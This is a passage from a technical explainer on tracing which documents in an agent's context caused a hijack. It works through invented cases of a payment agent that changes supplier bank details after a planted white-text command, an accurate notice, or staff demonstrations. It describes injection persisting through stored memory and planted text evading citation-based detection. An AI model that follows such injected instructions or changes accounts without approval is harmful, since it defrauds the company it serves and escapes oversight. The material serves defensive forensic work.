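If the proposed call doesn't reappear, the software blocks it. If the same tool reappears with different details, another model judges whether the proposed call still fits the user's request.

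The agent's earlier actions stay fixed in this second run. He and colleagues found that a second run allowed to proceed freely drifts from the first for harmless reasons, such as the agent making two calls together instead of separately. In the comparison, this ordinary variation would then look like an effect of the documents.

None of four standard attacks succeeded against the defended agents on AgentDojo's simulated tasks, with any of the four models tested. When an attacker knew the defence and could refine the text over 200 attempts, 6.6% of attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% on Llama 3.3 70B. The next-best defences let through 29.5% and 24.6% of attacks on the same models. With the defence, the average task on those two models took about three times as long, at 32 and 41 seconds.

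An investigator could use AttriGuard's rewriting for traceback, weakening one group of documents at a time. This would disturb the record less than deletion does, because the facts and cross-references stay in place. The AttriGuard experiments did not test this use, and it would not reveal a false statement, because the rewriting is designed to preserve what a document claims.

The method also repeats the agent's earlier messages unchanged, so the second run would include the note about bank details. The agent might then still make the call, even though an outsider's email had prompted the note.

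### When the instruction has been copied

Many agents save notes that later sessions read. Suppose the supplier agent read the email in March, stored the rule "apply new bank details without asking", and changed the account in May. The context from May contains the rule but not the email, so searching that context cannot find the email. Deleting the email would not change the agent's behaviour.

In a similar case from Chen and colleagues, an instruction in stored memory is the main cause of an agent later disclosing banking records. The labeled cause is the stored memory, so a method can get the answer right without explaining how the instruction got there.

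To trace the cause back past the rule, the investigator needs the March log of the session that saved it. The investigator then repeats the search in that earlier context to find what made the model save the rule. If both contexts hold 1,024 items and every test is reliable, repeatedly halving the context finds the rule in ten runs and the email in another ten. Each further copy in the chain adds another search.

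Sometimes the email and its copy are in the same context. If either is enough to make the agent act, they form an any-of cause, and the investigator can find both with inclusion tests. If the email works only by making the agent write the copy, testing the next action reveals only the copy. To find the email, the investigator has to run the agent forward from it.

Summaries cause the same difficulty. When a context becomes too long, the software may replace the older part with a summary, which can preserve an instruction but drop any sign of who gave it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment that rebuilt agent runs at 590 such points and continued each one several times, with the new summary and with a less compressed history. After an incident, it would be useful to compare the original summary with one regenerated without the suspect document. Deleting the document but keeping the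 old summary tests very little, because the summary may still contain the document's instruction.

The agent's own copy of a rule may even be more persuasive than the original. In another study that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, researchers moved the same wrong claims from a model's own reasoning to messages labelled as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The models then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. A test should therefore keep each item's label, because a rule that influenced the agent as its own note may not do so as an outsider's email.

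Copies can also end up outside the context. The agent might have put the new account number in a shared spreadsheet or a payment template, where another agent will read it as company data. Such leftovers can greatly affect later work. In a coding benchmark that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each task began with a clean copy of the software, but 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier work.

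Deleting the stored rule would stop the behaviour for now, but the agent could read the email again and save another rule. The company has to remove the email, the rule and anything the agent wrote based on them, then run the agent from a restored state to check that the rule doesn't come back.

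## Which method should an incident team run, and in what order?

Official guidance on AI incidents is recent, and it is more useful for keeping evidence than for finding causes. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published by the US standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices, one of which is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, but they may also apply to companies that deploy them.

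The three agencies focus on *control incidents*, in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. They treat an action prompted by an injected command as instructed, so prompt injection doesn't count as the primary cause of a control incident. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposes a similar division between attacks on AI systems, which include prompt injection, and harm from misuse or malfunction. NIST plans separate work on each. A team may therefore need the result of the causal search to classify its incident. The manufacturer can't classify its own until it knows whether the agent followed the command in white type or the supplier's genuine notice.

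### What the guidance asks teams to keep

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) has the most detailed list of what to record. The list includes the text of prompts and outputs, the model's name and version, the documents retrieved, the tool calls, and an identifier that links events across systems. The coalition also wants teams to keep the raw output, because the same input may not produce it again.

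Many companies lack such records. Amazon Web Services (2026) reports that its customers do not have prompt logs, model version histories or traces of agents' decisions, and warns that this evidence will not exist unless someone collects it beforehand. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues in an abstract published by NIST (2026) that forensic work fails unless a team has captured what it needs to reproduce the run.

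None of this explains how to find the document or example responsible. The coalition's section on forensics suggests asking whether an attacker modified a prompt or bypassed a safeguard, but gives no procedure for working out which of several hundred documents changed the output. Its advice on repair includes removing poisoned data, which a team can do only once it has identified that data. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025), from the software security organisation OWASP, recommends inspecting the wording of inputs for signs of an attack, but inspection can miss a cause that looks harmless.

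More guidance may follow. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection and an update to the agency's general incident-response guide as future work. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term NIST now uses.)

### Before the first test

The team should first stop the harm without destroying the evidence. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, and recommends deciding before deployment what to do with the system in the meantime. The team could let the supplier agent keep answering questions about invoices but remove its permission to edit accounts. The coalition's containment measures include resetting an agent's memory and purging its conversation history. Before doing either, the team has to make the forensic copies that the coalition also recommends.

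For a search by reruns, the copy should contain:

- the full text of every item, in the order and form in which the model received it;
- the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the exact model version and the sampling settings;
- the original output, with every tool call and result;
- the agent's stored notes, and the state of any mailbox, files or database it could reach.

Links and search queries are not enough to rebuild the context, because the content they lead to can change. The person who posted the Cline issue changed its title within minutes, and a saved query may return different documents the next day. The Cloud Security Alliance's minimum list covers prompts and retrieval queries but does not separately mention the retrieved documents. A team that followed the list and took "prompt" to mean only what the user typed would be unable to rebuild the context.

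### The order of work

1. Run the full context repeatedly to estimate the behaviour rate. If the agent changes the account number in 6 of 20 runs, the 95% Wilson interval, which Shah's replay software also uses, goes from 15% to 52%. Twenty runs are therefore enough to plan a search but not to measure a small improvement.
2. Run the instruction without any items. If the behaviour still appears at a similar rate, the documents are not the cause.
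3. Delete every item that an outsider could have written, then run those items without the rest. Suppose that 512 of the incident's 1,024 items came from outside. If the behaviour appears only when they are present, the number of candidates has halved. "Outside" should include any internal place where many people can post. Wang and colleagues describe an attack on Slack's AI search in which the malicious text sits in a public channel.
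4. Rank the remaining candidates with attention weights or, for a closed model, a strong model's citations. Run the top five together, which takes 3,000 tokens per run.
5. If those five do not produce the behaviour, search all the remaining candidates in pools. A random split into halves shows whether to use inclusion or removal tests.
6. Confirm each suspect with new runs.
7. Delete the confirmed culprits and repeat the first step. If the behaviour continues, search again.

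The team can test an obvious suspect first, since testing it alone takes only 2,200 tokens per run. The team should run all these tests with dummy tools in an isolated system. The coalition warns that attackers can target AI-based forensic tools, which would include a model that judges outputs or cites suspects.

As a last step, which is easy to neglect, a team should search the agent's memory and anything it wrote before declaring the incident over. Chen and colleagues point out that a recovery has to cover every place where the same influence could become active again, even though one successful path is enough to establish an attack. They found little evidence in the research they surveyed that current methods repair the copies an agent has made, or that repairs last once the agent starts learning again.

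### Confirming a suspect in both directions

The team needs two experiments to confirm a suspect. In the first, it deletes the suspect from the logged context, and the behaviour should stop. In the second, it adds the suspect to a *clean context*, meaning one that does not produce the behaviour by itself, such as the documents from a similar request the week before. The behaviour should then return. Testing the suspect with only the instruction uses far fewer tokens, but it leaves out the ordinary documents that might weaken the suspect's effect.

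If a single item caused the hijack, deleting it stops the hijack and adding it to a clean context reproduces it. If any one of several items is enough (an any-of cause), adding one to a clean context reproduces the hijack but deleting it from the original context doesn't stop it, so the team should leave that item out and keep searching. If several items are all needed (an all-of cause), deleting one stops the hijack but adding it alone doesn't reproduce it, so the team has to add all the suspects together, then leave out one at a time to see which are needed. If the hijack takes a certain number of items (a threshold cause), deleting or adding just one usually makes no difference, so the team has to delete or add the whole group.

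The confirming runs must be new. A search over noisy results tends to pick an item that stood out partly by chance, so counting those results again would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

The two directions also need different numbers of runs. If the controls are clean, a single appearance after adding the suspect is strong evidence that it can cause the behaviour. Showing that deletion worked takes longer. If the true rate after deletion is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that *n* clean runs still allow at 95% confidence:

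*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Clean runs after deletion | Highest rate still allowed | Input tokens for the incident | Cost at $2 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 21% | 2.7 million | $5 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 6.2 million | $12 |
| 59 | 5% | 12.2 million | $24 |
| 299 | 1% | 61.8 million | $124 |

Thirteen clean runs are enough to show that a rate of 30% has fallen, but not that the agent is safe. If a second culprit still causes the behaviour in 10% of runs, 13 runs in a row will be clean a quarter of the time. Even 30 clean runs are consistent with a rate of about 10%. At that rate, an agent that handles 40 such requests a day would make about four unwanted account changes daily.

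These runs all use the same input, so a team with its own hardware can process the 206,600 tokens once, cache the results and generate as many outputs as it needs. With caching, 299 runs take much less compute than you would expect from the table.

### The methods compared

The figures below are calculated for the incident and assume reliable tests. The ddmin figures assume a pair of culprits, and the rest assume one.

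| Method | Access needed | Runs | Input tokens (millions) | Causes handled | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a model for citations | Text | 1 | 0.2 | Ranks suspects only | Planted text can ask the model not to cite it |
| Average attention | Attention weights | 1 | 0.2 | Ranks suspects only | Culprits dilute one another's scores |
| AttnTrace | Attention weights, possibly from a stand-in | 30 | 2.5 | Ranks any-of and all-of culprits | May favour text that merely repeats the output |
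| Deleting a whole block | Text | 1 | At most 0.2 | Any cause that needs the block | Does not identify items within the block |
| Halving by inclusion | Text | 10 | 0.2 | Single, any-of | Ends on an innocent item if culprits need each other |
| Shortest opening stretch | Text | 10 | 1.0 | Threshold | The item it names depends on the order |
| Halving by removal | Text | 10 | 1.9 | Single, all-of | Ends on an innocent item if culprits are redundant |
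| ddmin | Text | 65 | 1.6 | Single, all-of, mixed | Returns only one of several sufficient sets |
| Every item alone | Text | 1,024 | 2.3 | Single, any-of | Misses culprits that need each other |
| ContextCite | Token probabilities | 64 | 6.7 | A few culprits | Gives low scores to redundant culprits and large groups |
| TracLLM with Shapley values | Text or token probabilities | 1,560 | 49 | Any-of, all-of | Can miss a second copy in a mixed cause |
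| Leave-one-out | Text or token probabilities | 1,024 | 212 | Single, all-of | Redundant culprits score near zero |

Leave-one-out uses over 900 times as many tokens as halving by inclusion, yet it misses redundant culprits that halving finds, so a method that uses more tokens is not necessarily more general. For most teams, the sensible default is a ranking that uses few tokens, followed by halving, then ddmin if the two halves or the confirmation suggest a mixed cause. The three cases below are all invented versions of the supplier incident.

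### One planted command and an open model

In the first case, the company runs an open model on its own hardware. The agent changes the account number in 20 of 20 runs, so the true rate is at least 86% with 95% confidence. A single clean result could still be a miss. If the pool contained the culprit and its size didn't affect the rate, two clean results in a row would happen at most 2% of the time. The team therefore repeats every clean test once.

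The team runs the model once over the logged input and output to get the average attention for every item. The top five include the command in white type, the supplier's genuine notice and the form, because all three contain the new account number. The five together reproduce the behaviour, but when the team tests each one alone, only the command reproduces it.

The ranking and these tests, including the repeats, use about 230,000 tokens and take four rounds. Halving would use about as many tokens if no test needed repeating, but it would take at least ten rounds. If the five had failed twice, the team would have gone on to halving and lost little. AttnTrace would not be worth using here because it uses 11 times as many tokens as halving.

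The team then deletes the email with the command and gets 59 clean runs. Adding the email to the previous week's context brings the behaviour back. The team decides to remove the email and any notes based on it, block the sender and treat the incident as an attack. The genuine notice can stay. Before restoring the agent's permission to edit accounts, the company should also require a person to approve such edits, because the next command will come from a different address.

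### A closed model that misbehaves in 30% of runs

In the second case, the model's provider returns only text, and the agent changes the account number in 6 of 20 runs. The team may not be able to lower the temperature, since Shah notes that current frontier models may not accept that setting. The team should start quickly and request the exact model version in every call, because it can't repeat the experiment once the provider withdraws that version.

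The instruction alone produces no changes in 300 runs. With the 512 outside items deleted, all 13 runs are clean, so the internal documents are probably not enough to cause the behaviour. The team asks a strong model which items support the account change, then tests the five it cites together, planning to stop when the behaviour appears or after 13 clean runs. The behaviour appears on the fourth run. The team then tests the five items one at a time, in rotation, which takes about 15 more short runs on average and identifies the supplier's genuine notice.

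If all 13 runs had been clean, the team would next have alternated between random halves, which takes about 62 runs. If neither half had produced the behaviour in 13 runs, the team would have switched to removal tests, which also need up to 13 runs each.

With the notice deleted, the change doesn't appear in 30 runs. Adding the notice to a clean context also triggers the change. The whole investigation costs about $26 in input tokens, nearly half of it for those 30 runs.

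The company should stop the agent from changing bank details without a person's approval, rather than delete the notice. The notice is accurate, the accounts department needs it, and other suppliers will send similar ones. Neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to make the change, so this would probably be a control incident under the definition used by NIST, NSA and CISA.

### A long run of demonstrations

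In the third case, the cause is the 44 demonstrations in which staff update account details without asking, and the behaviour rate follows the invented curve used earlier. Deleting the outside items changes nothing, which suggests an internal cause. Each random half contains about 22 of the demonstrations and still produces the behaviour, which misleadingly suggests an any-of cause.

The clue is that the rate falls with every split:

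| Demonstrations left | 44 | 22 | 11 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rate | 30% | 18% | 9% | about 3% |

By the second split, 13 runs of a pool would miss the behaviour almost a third of the time, so continuing to split would eventually lead to an arbitrary document. The team can instead compare the full context with a quarter of it. About 50 runs of each would usually detect the fall from 30% to 9%. The shorter context could also cause the fall, so the next test should move one type of item at a time and keep the length constant.

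The team replaces all 44 demonstrations with examples of equal length in which staff ask for approval before changing an account. The agent makes no changes in 59 runs, which puts the remaining rate below 5%. The team can then test the original block without the other documents, which takes 10,800 tokens per run. If those documents have no effect, the behaviour should appear in about six of 20 runs.

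The team decides to quarantine the whole block because, on this curve, at most three of the 44 examples could stay if the company wanted a rate below 1%. Microsoft warns on its security blog that an AI investigation "may narrow the contributing factors without isolating one defect", but here the team can act on the whole block without ranking the examples in it.

The agent must still do its ordinary work with the replacement examples, so the team should rerun a sample of past requests and check the answers. The team then needs to change the software that selects demonstrations, because if it keeps copying recent staff behaviour into the context, the agent will gradually collect another 44 demonstrations like those the team replaced.
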